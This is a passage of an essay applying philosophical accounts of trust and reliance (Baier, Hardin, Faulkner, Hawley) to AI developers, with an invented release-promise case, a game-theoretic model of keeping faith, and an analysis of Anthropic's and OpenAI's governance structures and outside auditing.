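# Can AI developers be trusted, or should verification and monitoring take the place of trust?

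## Trust and reliance, and what people count on AI developers for

An AI developer is a company that builds and releases advanced AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Before releasing a model, the company usually tests it for dangerous abilities, judges whether the results are acceptable, and tells the public some of what it found. Several developers have also published a safety framework, a statement of which dangers they test for and what they will do if they find them. Hardly anyone outside the company sees the tests, so when it says a model is fit to release, other people must either take its word or find a way to check.

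Philosophers have debated the nature of trust since the 1980s, but mostly as a relationship between two people, and much of what they say is hard to apply to a company. Their distinctions are still useful because people mean several different things by "trust" when they talk about AI.

### Trust, reliance and betrayal

Trust usually takes the form "A trusts B to do X", where A is the trustor and B the trustee. The formula comes from the political scientist Russell Hardin, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* adopts it for most cases. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives the example of trusting a neighbour to water your plants but not to look after your daughter. Some philosophers think that "A trusts B" is the more basic form, since an infant trusts its mother with no particular task in mind. That may well be right about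 infants, but trust in a company is hard to describe without naming the task. Someone may trust a developer to keep her conversations private but not to delay a profitable product.

Reliance is broader than trust. To rely on someone or something is to act on the expectation that they will behave in a certain way, and we rely on shelves, alarm clocks and the weather as well as on people. Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) is largely responsible for making what trust adds to reliance a standing problem in philosophy. Baier imagines a local shop where someone has deliberately poisoned some of the food. The customers may have no choice but to go on buying there. They now rely on new security guards to frighten off poisoners, and on the shopkeeper's concern for his profits, but they have lost the trust they had before. Baier allows that they may also trust the shopkeeper to want them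 unharmed, at least as long as this does not get in the way of his profits.

Baier distinguishes trust from reliance by what happens when each fails. Immanuel Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, he would have disappointed them but not wronged them, because the habit they were counting on had nothing to do with them. Trust, Baier wrote, can be "betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". She explains that when we trust someone, we depend on their good will towards us. An alarm clock has no good will, so it can disappoint us but not betray us. Many philosophers keep the test but reject this explanation, so it is safest to say that trust is reliance plus something that makes betrayal possible, and that philosophers disagree about what that is.

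*Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* objects that people who cite Baier often omit her phrase "or at least let down". A goalkeeper whose defender fails to cover the near post feels let down, not just disappointed, but nobody would call it betrayal. An author who misses a journal's deadline also lets the editor down, but sending the finished paper to a rival journal would betray him. On this view, betrayal in the strict sense is possible only in relationships that depend on loyalty, so a company that breaks a safety promise may have let the public down without betraying it. The correction is fair, but it doesn't change the distinction between trust and reliance, because people can reasonably resent being let down, while it makes no sense to resent a clock they merely rely on.

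Trustworthiness is the quality in a trustee that makes trust in it well placed. Trust is the trustor's attitude, and either can exist without the other. Verification means using evidence independent of the developer's word to establish whether a particular claim is true. Monitoring is ongoing observation of conduct to detect breaches. A sanction is a penalty that someone imposes for a detected breach, such as a fine, a lost licence or lost business.

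### Who depends on developers, and for what

Users are the most obvious group who trust AI developers. They count on the developer to build something that works, to protect what they confide to it, and not to turn it against them. Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024), in *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, give the example of an assistant that seems to book holidays as a well-informed friend would, but favours the airlines and hotels that have paid for access to the user. The user would have trouble finding this out, because users mostly do not know what the system optimises for or which safety checks the developer ran.

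Even business customers, which can employ engineers and negotiate contracts, may rely on a supplier more than the evidence justifies. Balayn and Yurrita (2025) interviewed 71 practitioners in the supply chains that run from large language models to finished products. They found that this can happen where one organisation hands over to the next, if the customer knows little about the rest of the chain or is the weaker party. A firm that sells record-keeping software to hospitals and builds it on another company's model depends on how well that company tested the model.

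People who never use AI products depend on developers as much as anyone does. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside inspection of the leading companies, lists the use of their systems in cyberattacks and the theft of sensitive data among the things developers need to prevent. A victim of such an attack may never have used a chatbot. Non-users also have the least influence over the developer, because they have no terms of service with it and no subscription to cancel.

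Governments count on developers for information. In the United States, leading companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, and *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) turns these into criteria that outsiders can score, such as whether a company publicly reports its safety evaluations. Unlike others who rely on developers, governments can pass laws and impose fines. But as long as the commitments are voluntary and developers write the reports, governments too are largely taking developers at their word.

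Employees also rely on AI developers, but they are easy to overlook because from outside they look like part of the company. The White House commitments include one to empower trust and safety teams, and members of those teams would be the first to notice if a company did not mean it. A safety researcher counts on her employer to act on what she finds and to describe it honestly in public. She sees far more than a user does, but she may not see the meeting where someone decides to release the system despite her findings.

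### The system and the company behind it

All these people may also trust or distrust the AI system itself, which is separate from trusting its developer. Manzini and colleagues, who all work at Google, ask whether the assistant and its developer are each competent and aligned, meaning that their aims fit the user's interests and values. An assistant will be competent only if its developer has the skill to make it so, and aligned only if the developer also has the necessary motives and commitments. They say the system itself cannot truly betray anyone, because it lacks the psychological states that betrayal requires. People often experience their dealings with a chatbot as a relationship of trust and may feel betrayed by it, but on this view their complaint belongs with the company.

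Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, draw a similar distinction from the engineering side. They define trusting a model as believing that it will uphold some stated contract, for instance that it will not discriminate by race, and accepting the risk that it may not. Such trust is warranted only if the model's trustworthiness causes it. In principle, one could test this by secretly making the model worse and seeing whether people's trust falls. If it doesn't, something else was causing it, perhaps an attractive interface. They regard trusting a model because one trusts its maker as interpersonal trust by proxy, and leave it outside their theory. Their notion of warrant does not carry over to people, who may be able and willing to do what they were trusted to do but fail because they fall ill.

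The restriction is sensible, but a rougher version of the test is still useful for judging AI developers. It asks whether people would have less confidence in a company if it had done its safety testing badly. If not, their confidence is based on the company's manner or reputation rather than its testing.

*Beyond Abstract Compliance* (2026) argues that talk of "trustworthy AI" moves trust from human actors to technical artefacts and can hide the responsibility of the institutions that made them. Survey researchers sometimes measure trust in the technology and trust in the industry separately. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) measures the first with questions about chatbots, language models, robots and game-playing AI. For the second, it asks how far people trust the companies, whether they trust the makers of large language models to put safety over profits, and whether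 they trust an AI's creators to control all its current and future versions. The study averages these three answers, so a respondent who thinks the companies mean well but lack the ability to control their AI can get the same score as one who thinks they are able but greedy, though the two have reason to want very different remedies.

### The release promise

We can apply these ideas to an invented case, which we will call the release promise. Suppose that in March a developer promises not to release its next model until the model passes two safety tests. One tests whether the model gives a beginner real help towards making a biological weapon, and the other tests whether it can break into a well-defended computer network unaided. The company publishes the pass mark for both. In September it announces that the model has passed and releases it the same day. Nobody outside the company watched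 the tests.

The public is counting on the company to hold the model back until it passes its tests, and to tell the truth about whether it passed. Both leave a good deal to the company's judgement, since it has to decide which version of the model to test, how hard the testers should push it, and what to do about a result that falls just short. Baier thought that such discretion makes trust useful but also dangerous, because a trustee who abuses it can pass the outcome off as an honest decision. We leave surgeons and plumbers to judge what needs doing, so we also have to trust them not to mislead us about how they used that freedom.

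A promise is supposed to reduce the danger. Baier, following David Hume, describes promising as a social invention that lets us count on self-interested strangers, for a limited time and on a limited matter, because anyone who breaks a promise loses the trust of others. Its great merit is that the terms are explicit, so everyone knows what would count as a breach. The release promise has explicit terms, but a breach could go unnoticed. Baier also observes that the people who use promises and contracts are mainly those with roughly equal power to enforce the rules. That hardly describes a large technology company and a member of the public who has never bought anything from it.

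Readers of the September announcement cannot tell which of four possible histories lies behind it. Everything may have happened as described. The company may have tested in good faith but designed the tests badly, so that a dangerous model passed, which would give the public a serious complaint about its competence. It may have tested an earlier, weaker version and concealed this, which people would call a betrayal of trust. Or it may have kept its promise in full, but only because a government inspector was in the building. Hinchman argues in *Disappointed Yet Unbetrayed* that a trustee who performs only under coercion betrays the trust without disappointing it.

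### Two questions

In the version with the inspector, a philosopher may say that something has gone wrong because the company showed the public no regard. Most people who have to live with the model, though, would settle for having an inspector.

Philosophers disagree about whether one can coherently trust a company such as an AI developer, in the sense of trust that allows for betrayal. Baier took it for granted that one can, and listed firms and nations among the "artificial" persons we trust. Karen Jones, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, held that only things with wills can be trusted, and counted firms and government bodies among them. Katherine Hawley questioned whether the distinction between trust and reliance is of much use for organisations, and Pouryousefi and Tallant, in *On the possibility of a normative account of corporate trust*, find it far from clear that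 accounts built on personal relationships extend to institutions. *AI and Trust* (2024), on the blog Schneier on Security, argues that we mistake corporations for friends because we use one word for both our bond with a friend and our dependence on a predictable service.

Part of this disagreement is about what "trust" means. Nickel (2017), in *Being Pragmatic about Trust*, describes a game in which Francesca can give George $20, which he will turn into $80, and George alone decides whether she gets any of it back. She gives him the money because she thinks he regards her as an enemy and likes to keep his enemies close. Many social scientists would say that she trusts him, but most philosophers would not. Nickel favours the broader usage because calculated reliance like hers can lead to cooperation and institutions, just as warmer attitudes can. In this broader sense, people can clearly trust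 a company, since they rely on companies every day. But Francesca could hardly accuse George of betrayal if he kept the money, because she expected only cunning from him, and the dispute is about whether the public could accuse a developer of betrayal. Even if trust in a developer is coherent, it may be misplaced, and on Hardin's account that depends on whether the company has reason to count the public's interests among its own.

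The other question, if trust turns out to be incoherent or misplaced, is whether checking can serve the same purpose. One old suggestion is that it already does. Baier said that she trusts her plumber to do "a nonsubversive plumbing job". An essay in The Hedgehog Review (2001) replied that this is not quite true, because she knows that if he does a bad job she can complain, refuse to hire him again and warn the neighbours. Her confidence is in an arrangement. The sociologist Susan Shapiro studied such arrangements across whole societies, under the name of impersonal trust. *Trust or Check?* (2026), a mathematical model of users and AI developers, defines trust as reduced monitoring, so more trust means less monitoring.

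To check the release promise, someone other than the developer would have to establish which model was tested and how it performed. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends giving independent auditors deep access to non-public information, so that companies are no longer "grading their own homework". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes among its research directions hardware that would let a company prove it is keeping a commitment without revealing its secrets. Manzini and colleagues think this general kind of evidence can largely replace direct trust in developers, but they expect some trust will always be necessary because the systems are so complex and opaque. Some of that trust would have to go to the auditors, since most people would learn their verdict on the September tests only from another announcement.

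## Whether an AI developer has reason to take the public's interests as its own

Hardin's account of trust does not require good will, so it seems easier than Baier's to apply to a company. A company could have reason to look after people's interests even if nobody in it was especially kind.

### Encapsulated interest

Hardin (2002) argues in *Trust and Trustworthiness* that I trust you about some matter because I think you want our relationship to continue. Neglecting my interests would put the relationship at risk, so you have your own interest in taking them into account. Hardin calls this encapsulated interest because your interests have come to contain mine.

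Trust in this sense is a belief about the trustee's motives, so the trustor also has to know something about them. If I can't tell whether you value our relationship, I have no grounds for trusting you, even if you do value it. Hardin (2004) says in *Internet Capital* that people usually learn this through repeated dealings in which both have something to lose. I need to believe only that you have a strong interest in not letting me down, not that you never will.

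Encapsulation requires more than interests that happen to coincide. Suppose a developer guards its servers closely because it fears that rivals will steal its models. Its customers' conversations are safe too, but only because they happen to be on the same servers. If the company moved its models elsewhere, it would have no reason to keep guarding the conversations. A developer that protects the conversations because it doesn't want to lose its customers has encapsulated their interests, and will go on protecting them for as long as it wants to keep those customers. People sometimes argue that we can count on AI companies to avoid a catastrophe because their own staff would suffer from it too. This argument relies on coinciding interests. It may be a good argument about disasters that would kill everyone, but it doesn't cover an attack on a hospital's computers using the company's model,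 which need not harm the company's staff.

Hardin also doesn't count obedience under threat as trust. If I point a gun at you, I know what you will do, but that knowledge isn't trust. Farrell (2004), in *Trust, Distrust, and Power*, uses this example to answer the philosopher Lawrence Becker, who held that trust of Hardin's kind amounts to knowledge and power. Farrell replies that power can sometimes lead to trust but is distinct from it. The two are hard to separate for companies, though. A customer who provides a tenth of a developer's income has power over it, and the developer's wish to keep that customer is what Hardin means by valuing a relationship.

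Hardin wrote that in his dealings with stores "trust is not an issue" and that he asks only competence of them, including the competence to see that they need their customers to come back. His example is John Wanamaker, whose Philadelphia department store took back anything it had sold for a full refund, when nearly every other seller left buyers to look out for themselves. Hardin thinks reputation matters because a firm that cares about its future reputation has an interest in treating customers fairly now, and that it is a mistake to treat reputation as a record of past character. Whether or not we call this trust, the firm, like two neighbours who trade favours, keeps its commitments because it wants to go on dealing.

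Unlike Wanamaker's customers, who could see for themselves whether a coat was torn, an AI developer's customers can't see whether it properly tested its model's ability to help with biological weapons. Hardin noticed a similar problem with university students, who often can't judge how competent their teachers are but can tell how entertaining they are. A developer's reputation among its users depends on what they notice, which is mostly whether its products are useful and pleasant, so that reputation could survive years of poor safety testing.

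### When keeping faith pays

Hardin makes his argument in words, but game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that depend on what other people do, has a standard way to state it. Let v be what the relationship is worth to the trustee in each period, say a year, and let G be the one-time gain from a breach. After a breach, the trustor never deals with the trustee again. A gain next year usually counts for less than the same gain today, and next year may not come, so we multiply next year's v by a number δ between 0 and 1, the following year's by δ², and so on. By keeping faith, the trustee keeps a future worth

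δv + δ²v + δ³v + … = δv/(1 − δ)

and so it has reason to keep faith as long as G ≤ δv/(1 − δ).

Suppose a relationship is worth 10 a year to the trustee and a breach would bring in 40. If δ is 0.9, the future is worth 0.9 × 10 / 0.1 = 90, so the trustee honors the trust. If δ is 0.5, the future is worth only 10, and the trustee gains more from the breach and commits it. The two options are equal at δ = 0.8, where the future is worth exactly 40. The trustee may be equally greedy in all these cases, since the examples vary only δ, which is how much next year counts.

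That weight combines patience with the chance that the relationship will last. A patient company might value next year's income at 95 per cent of this year's. But if it also sees one chance in five that it will have lost these customers by then for some other reason, δ falls to 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76, the future is worth about 32, and the company would do better to take the 40.

The relationship must also have no known end. Faulkner (2018), in *Finding Trust in Government*, recalls Hume's two farmers, each of whom needs the other's help to bring in his corn. Neither will help first, because he expects the other not to return the help, and both lose their harvests. Farmers who expect to be neighbours indefinitely can escape this, but Faulkner points out that they can't if the number of future harvests is fixed. Neither has a reason to help with the last harvest, so neither would lose any future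 help by cheating at the one before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier harvest.

Real customers are also more forgiving than the formula assumes. With δ at 0.9, they would have to stay away for six years before the company lost more than 40. If they came back after three, it would lose only about 24. Customers may also never find out, and if the chance of discovery is below about 44 per cent, the expected loss is less than 40 even if discovery would make everyone leave for good. Nobody outside the company watched the tests in the release promise, so the chance of discovery in that case could be much lower.

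### Who has a relationship to withdraw

A large developer's subscriptions may together be worth more than anything else it has, but a single one is worth almost nothing to it. Users can therefore punish a breach only if a great many of them leave at about the same time. Each has a reason to stay if the product is good, since leaving alone makes no difference. As a result, users are better protected against faults that annoy all of them at once, such as a leak of their conversations, than against a skipped safety test.

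A bank that spends millions a year on a model is in a stronger position. It can write requirements into its contract and threaten to move to another supplier, so its interests are among those a developer is most likely to take as its own. But those interests may differ from the public's. The bank might well prefer to get a new model on time rather than wait for another month of testing, and the developer would have a good commercial reason to oblige.

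A developer has a lot to lose by falling out with a government, which may also be a large customer. But governments also want benefits from AI companies, such as economic growth and military advantage, and a government that badly wants the next model may overlook a broken promise about the last one. Employees are fewer and harder to replace than users. If a safety researcher resigns because her employer ignored her findings, the company loses her skill, and other researchers may hesitate to join. A threat to resign has force only if she is willing to carry it out, though, and she may own stock that will be worth more if the company releases the model.

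For people who have never used a developer's products, v is zero, so the right-hand side of the condition is zero however patient the company is, and any gain makes a breach worthwhile. Some of these people may share an interest with a customer. The rest depend on others to act for them, such as users who cancel over harm to strangers or a government that threatens fines. That can work, but a company that responds to such pressure has encapsulated the interests of the users or the government, and will look after the strangers for as long as those users or that government insist on it.

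Competition affects the calculation in both directions. Without rivals, customers could hardly threaten to leave, so v would be safe whatever the company did. With rivals close behind, the first company to release a better model may win customers from the others, which raises G. A company that fears it will soon be out of business also has less reason to care about later years, which lowers δ. Anthropic has told prospective investors that it expects AI to do more and more of the work of improving AI. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz's close reading of the prospectus, the company claims that its business will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. Anyone who believed that would see a delay for safety as a threat to the company's future. Customers may also be less willing to switch over a test they can't see than for a better product.

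The problem is worse when the harm is irreversible, because the condition doesn't include how much harm a breach does. G is the company's gain and v is what the company would lose. Whether releasing the model in September might lead to a thousand deaths or a million, the company's calculation is the same unless it would lose something from the deaths too. Losing customers afterwards could not undo them. Hardin accepted that people can rely on a relationship only so far. He asked who would sell a house in return for a promise, with no legal force, of monthly payments for the next twenty years, when even people who get on well would want a contract. And if a developer expected one model to make it so rich that it no longer needed its present customers, it would be like Hume's farmer at the last harvest.

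### What citizens know about those who govern them

Hardin was also sceptical about trust in government, for reasons that are relevant to companies. In *Do we want trust in government?* (1999), he distinguishes trusting one's fellow citizens because a government keeps order from trusting the government itself. Almost everyone except anarchists thinks the first is possible. The idea of trusting the government itself goes back at least to John Locke, who wrote that society gives its governors power with an "express or tacit Trust" that they will use it for society's good.

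In his 2002 book, Hardin concluded that trusting the government is "conceptually and epistemologically impossible" for most citizens of large modern societies. The conceptual difficulty is that trust depends on a relationship the trustee values, and an official's decisions affect too many people for her to have a relationship with most of them. The epistemological difficulty is that citizens don't know enough about an official's motives to judge whether she has taken their interests as her own. They may still be confident that the government will behave as it usually has. Hardin thought this confidence was reasonable, but did not call it trust.

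Much the same conceptual difficulty applies to AI developers. A company can value its customers as a group, but it cannot have the kind of relationship with each of them that Hardin describes between people who exchange favours over many years. People who don't use a developer's products are in a weaker position with it than citizens are with their government, because citizens can at least vote.

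Companies are usually easier to predict than officials, because we can expect them to want to make money. Hardin knew nothing about the private motives of the people who ran Amazon, but he could see that it needed repeat customers, and he thought that was enough. Some AI developers, however, say they will put other things ahead of profit when it matters. Anthropic warns investors that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with its financial interests, even in the long term, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. This may be good for the public, but it makes the company harder to predict. An outsider has to know how its leaders weigh their mission against its income, which is the sort of knowledge that Hardin said citizens lack about officials.

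In *Government without trust*, Hardin (2013) did not find the lack of trust in government especially worrying. He suggests that trust may be declining simply because government plays a smaller role in a globalised economy, so people need it less and have less need to trust it. This explanation offers no reassurance about AI developers, because people are coming to depend on them more.

Faulkner thinks Hardin is wrong to say we cannot trust government, and he begins by distinguishing two kinds of trust. Predictive trust is relying on someone and believing they will do what we expect, for whatever reason. Affective trust is relying on someone and expecting that they *ought* to do it because we are relying on them, and this is the kind they can betray. For example, if you have agreed to meet me in a café, I think you ought to come partly because you know I am waiting.

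Faulkner argues that citizens should not want an official to be moved by their personally counting on her. If I apply for a permit, she should decide on the facts of my case, and she would be corrupt if she did me a favour because I was relying on her. Predictive trust is enough, and citizens can have good evidence for it, such as a record of officials doing their jobs conscientiously. The philosopher Philip Pettit had objected that officials always have too much discretion for us to trust them on such impersonal grounds. Faulkner answers that every case of trust leaves some discretion, because no evidence can guarantee what another person will do.

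This is a good reply to Hardin's claim that trust in government is impossible, although part of the disagreement is over a word. Faulkner notes that his "predictive trust" in officials is close to Hardin's "confidence". The argument about corruption is more interesting for AI developers, because it suggests that encapsulated interest may be the wrong thing to want, even where a company has it. If a developer bends its testing schedule to please a valued customer, it has taken that customer's interests as its own, and other people bear the risk. We would rather it applied the same pass mark whoever was waiting for the model.

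However, there is little record to justify predictive trust in AI developers. A developer makes only a few major releases a year, and outsiders rarely see how it decided on them, whereas a government office may handle thousands of permits a year, and citizens can compare their experiences. The lack of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence that developers are careful, because a reckless company could release several dangerous models before anyone misused one badly. Developers have also changed their safety promises, which is some reason for caution about predicting their future conduct from their past conduct.

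Faulkner also allows for generalised trust, an optimistic expectation that a government will do the right thing, which people can have without knowing any particular official. He thinks it has benefits, including making people more willing to obey laws that nobody could enforce everywhere. But he thinks the optimism is justified only if there is evidence that the government behaves responsibly. The same must hold for optimism about a company, so anyone who wants to know whether it is justified still has to look for evidence that the company behaves responsibly.

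In *Trust without knowledge?*, Möllering (2013) makes the more basic objection that Hardin treats trust as though it could only be a judgement about how trustworthy the other party seems. He also denies that confidence and distrust are simple alternatives to trust, and suggests that some of what Hardin says about government as a whole should be studied as trust in a system. He agrees that people may overrate trust in government, but thinks Hardin goes too far in calling it impossible or unnecessary. Möllering (2024) has since supported the view that trusting is a skilful practice that varies with time and context.

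Möllering may well be right about how people trust. Someone who uses a chatbot for medical questions probably never worked out whether the company had encapsulated her interests. But this argument concerns whether people can trust without much knowledge, and the public also needs to know whether that trust is well placed. People may also use AI without trusting its developer. MacKenzie and Moore (2024), in *As if trust*, describe a man who has been told that others will finish a job in two weeks' time. He lacks the grounds to trust them and doesn't, but he acts as if he did. A hospital that buys software built on a developer's model may be doing the same, particularly if every other supplier would ask it to take just as much on faith.

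### Building the public's interests into the company

If customers and competition don't give a developer enough reason to protect the public, its founders may try to supply that reason through the company's structure. Weiss (2026), in *Aligned Restructuring of AI Startups*, calls this "aligned structuring" and bases the idea on Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's former cap on investors' profits.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so Delaware law requires its directors to balance shareholders' interests with a wider public benefit. The directors may turn down profits to do this, but the public can't force them to, because only shareholders can sue them for failing to strike the balance.

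The company therefore added the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, and says they are insulated from any financial interest in the company. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that this is a "purpose trust", which trustees manage for the sake of a goal rather than for beneficiaries, such as the children of the person who set it up. At first the trustees could choose one of Anthropic's five directors, with the number due to rise to two and then three.

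A single special share now lets the Trust elect and remove most of Anthropic's board, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The article draws on the prospectus for Anthropic's public share sale, which the company filed in October 2026 and later revised. Another special share carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters. It belongs to Founder LLC, a company in which each of the seven co-founders has one vote. Everyone who buys ordinary shares will split the remaining 49.9 per cent. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* adds that the founders' share also counts in the election of the directors whom the Trust does not choose.

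The Trust can force a change of directors, which is a serious power because directors can dismiss a chief executive. It doesn't run the company from day to day, so it can't order a test or hold back a model. It has a right to advance notice of certain board decisions that could materially affect the business. For the release promise, this would help only if the September release was one of those decisions and the company disclosed in the notice that it had tested an older version. If the trustees learned about the older version after the release, they could replace directors, but the model would already be in use.

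Still, the Trust has a great advantage on the repeated-dealing condition. Trustees who own no stock gain nothing when a release raises its price, so G is close to zero for them, and even a modest concern for the public should be enough to keep them faithful. The founders, by contrast, each held more than 240 million ordinary shares at the end of September 2026, according to Financial Express. All seven have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, which reduces their personal gain, although a founder with large charitable plans also has a reason to want the price to rise.

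So it matters who can overrule the trustees. Fortune reported in October 2026, in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk…*, that the Trust's power has no end date but can be amended. When Anthropic introduced the Trust in 2023, it said a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together could overrule the Trust. They are the people with the most to gain from a profitable release, and the ones the Trust would most need to restrain.

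Critics had worried about this before the October filing. One commenter on *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguished governance that is ineffective by design from governance that looks sound on paper but fails in practice. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reported an argument from Harvard Law School that investors could block the company's safety mission. The filing makes a veto by outside investors less likely, because they can't outvote Founder LLC on general matters. But it moves much of their power to the founders and none to the public.

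Founder control may nonetheless help. A chief executive who can't be voted out by impatient investors can give more weight to later years, which raises δ. But the same control equally protects founders who don't care about the public. The Straits Times points to Meta, which Mark Zuckerberg controls through his votes. Shareholder activists pressed the company about public policy issues for years, and it pushed back. In August 2026, it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety. Some of Meta's investors had been asking for more protection than Zuckerberg wanted to give.

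The founders' control of Anthropic will end once fewer than three of them have been left in Founder LLC for 90 days, according to Fortune. The board will then split into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, an old defence against hostile takeovers. Anthropic has also planned for the Trust's special share passing to someone with no commitment to its mission. The Standard reports that directors would still have to follow the public benefit provisions. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic after the founders leave, but thinks it looks like a body for good corporate governance, not AI safety.

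One odd result of the Trust's control of the board is that Nasdaq's rules exempt Anthropic from having an independent committee to nominate directors. The company has used the exemption to put its president and co-founder, Daniela Amodei, on its nominating committee.

OpenAI is the clearest example of a governance structure failing. A nonprofit board controlled the company and could dismiss its chief executive, and in November 2023 it dismissed Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats. Fan and Nguyen, two legal scholars, trace how the board changed before and after the dismissal. The employees had leverage because the company needed them. The board was meant to act for humanity in general, which had no similar leverage over the company.

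OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, with about a quarter of the shares in the business, which is now a public benefit corporation. The Foundation appoints the directors of the business and can remove them. Its safety committee can also require the business to take precautions, up to stopping the release of a model. Anthropic's trustees have no comparable power, the one that would matter most in September. OpenAI's directors must consider only the company's mission when deciding safety and security questions, under conditions that Delaware's attorney general announced at the time of the reorganisation.

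Other shareholders would find it hard to take these powers away, because Delaware law requires a company's board to approve a charter change before shareholders vote on it, and the Foundation picks the board. The Foundation could agree to weaken itself, however, and it would then mainly be up to the attorneys general of Delaware and California to object. The Foundation also has more to gain from a breach than Anthropic's trustees do, because its wealth depends on the value of the business. At first, nearly the same people sat on both boards, so the directors who could stop a model's release were mostly the ones who wanted it.

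Neither arrangement creates encapsulated interest in Hardin's sense, because neither gives the company a relationship with the public that it would want to keep. Both give a few people power and depend on them to care about the mission. Hardin accepted that we can trust someone we know is morally committed to keeping an agreement, but he thought we seldom know this about anyone. Most people who depend on Anthropic have never met one of its trustees and probably could not name one.

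## The argument that only persons can be trusted

Hardin doubted that outsiders could know enough about the people who run a large organisation to trust them. Other philosophers think a company is the wrong kind of thing to trust, so however much outsiders knew about an AI developer, they could only rely on it.

The argument for this view runs as follows:

1. If we trust someone and they let us down, it can be fitting to resent them or feel betrayed. If we merely rely on something, it can't.
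2. Resentment and feelings of betrayal are fitting only towards a being that can show or withhold regard for us.
3. Companies cannot show or withhold regard for anyone.
4. So we can rely on companies, but it is a mistake to trust them.

A feeling is fitting when its object is the way the feeling represents it. Someone may be terrified of a spider, but the fear isn't fitting if the spider is harmless. Likewise, the argument allows that people feel betrayed by companies, but implies that they are mistaken to feel that way.

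The first premise comes from Baier. The second draws on the philosopher P. F. Strawson, who in 1962 described "reactive attitudes" such as resentment and gratitude, which treat others as answerable for how they regard us. If someone treads on my hand, it hurts just as much whether he did it by accident or out of contempt, but I resent him only if he did it out of contempt. The third premise has defenders among philosophers who deny that companies can be morally responsible, mainly because companies have no feelings. Karen Jones would presumably reject it, since she counts firms among the things that have wills.

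### Hawley's question

Katherine Hawley makes the best-known case for doing without trust in organisations in *Trustworthy Groups and Organisations* (2017), and it does not depend on the claim that companies lack regard for people. She notes that philosophers expect any theory of trust between people to explain how trust differs from reliance. She argues that we could drop that distinction for groups, and think of a company or a hospital only as reliable or unreliable, and lose little compared with what we would lose by dropping it for individuals. She defends this claim first for what groups tell us, and then for our anger at them.

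We can learn things from people without their telling us anything. The bags under a colleague's eyes may show that she slept badly, and what she mutters in her sleep may show what she is afraid of. If these signs mislead us, she hasn't been untrustworthy. But when she asserts something, she takes responsibility for its truth, so we can hold it against her if it is false. According to what philosophers call the assurance view, this responsibility also gives her listener a special reason to believe her. Richard Moran defends the view by pointing out that speakers choose their words to make us believe something, so if we treated their words as mere evidence, they would look doctored. They are worth more than that only because the speaker takes responsibility for their truth.

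Hawley thinks this reasoning is much weaker when the speaker is a group. A spokeswoman's duty is to say what the company has decided to say, and she doesn't personally answer for its truth. Only the company could, and Hawley thinks we don't need to settle whether it does. In her view, a company's statements come from its internal procedures, not from free choice as a person's do, and we can ask whether those procedures tend to produce true statements. Refusing to believe a friend may insult her, but refusing to believe a company insults nobody, unless it is a way of insulting the people in it. Hawley also agrees with Deborah Tollefsen that we don't accept what groups say without some evidence that they are reliable. Miranda Fricker had argued that a group can offer real assurance if its members jointly commit to being trustworthy, but Hawley doubts that this gives us better reason to believe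 the group.

She compares a group's statement to a reading from a complicated machine. The people who design, operate and maintain the machine are responsible for making its readings accurate, though none of them asserts what the reading shows. We could treat the September announcement in the release promise the same way. Readers would ask who ran the two tests, who could alter the wording before it went out, and how accurate earlier announcements had proved, rather than whether the company was being honest.

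### Whether companies choose their words

Bennett (2023), in *Trusting groups*, replies that some organisations plainly do choose their words. He imagines hearing rumours that a local factory is polluting the water. He could take the company's public statements at face value, read the evidence it has submitted to the environmental regulator, or have the waste water tested. Only the first option relies on the company's word, and it exposes him to the danger that the company may have chosen its words to mislead him. Moran had the same danger in mind for individuals, so his reason for caring about assurance applies to companies too.

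Bennett is right about this. An AI developer's announcement goes through drafts, and somebody with authority decides whether to say that the model "passed" or that it "passed on the third attempt". Unlike a machine producing a reading, the people who write a company's announcements usually care which version would look better in the newspapers.

It doesn't follow that we need to trust the company. Bennett argues that we often need to trust organizations, using the example of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Most readers don't have the time or expertise to check the many studies its reports cite, so he thinks the reports will be of little use to them as evidence unless they can take the panel's word. But readers can have evidence about the panel, of the sort Hawley had in mind, without understanding its sources. They may know that scientists from many countries review its drafts,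 that its critics have a motive to find serious mistakes, and that its past reports have mostly held up.

The trouble for her view is that people have so little evidence of this sort about AI developers. If nobody outside the company watched the tests, and few people could have exposed a false announcement, the public can't judge how reliable the company's procedures are. Hawley's approach gives them sensible questions to ask but no way to get the answers. Telling them to trust the company instead wouldn't help, because they would then need some reason to think it was honest. In the factory case, anyone seriously worried would have the water tested.

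### Whether resentment fits a company

Hawley accepts that many people feel loyal to organisations, or betrayed by them. If groups can only be reliable or unreliable, such feelings are misplaced. She argues that we can keep most of what matters about these feelings by directing them elsewhere.

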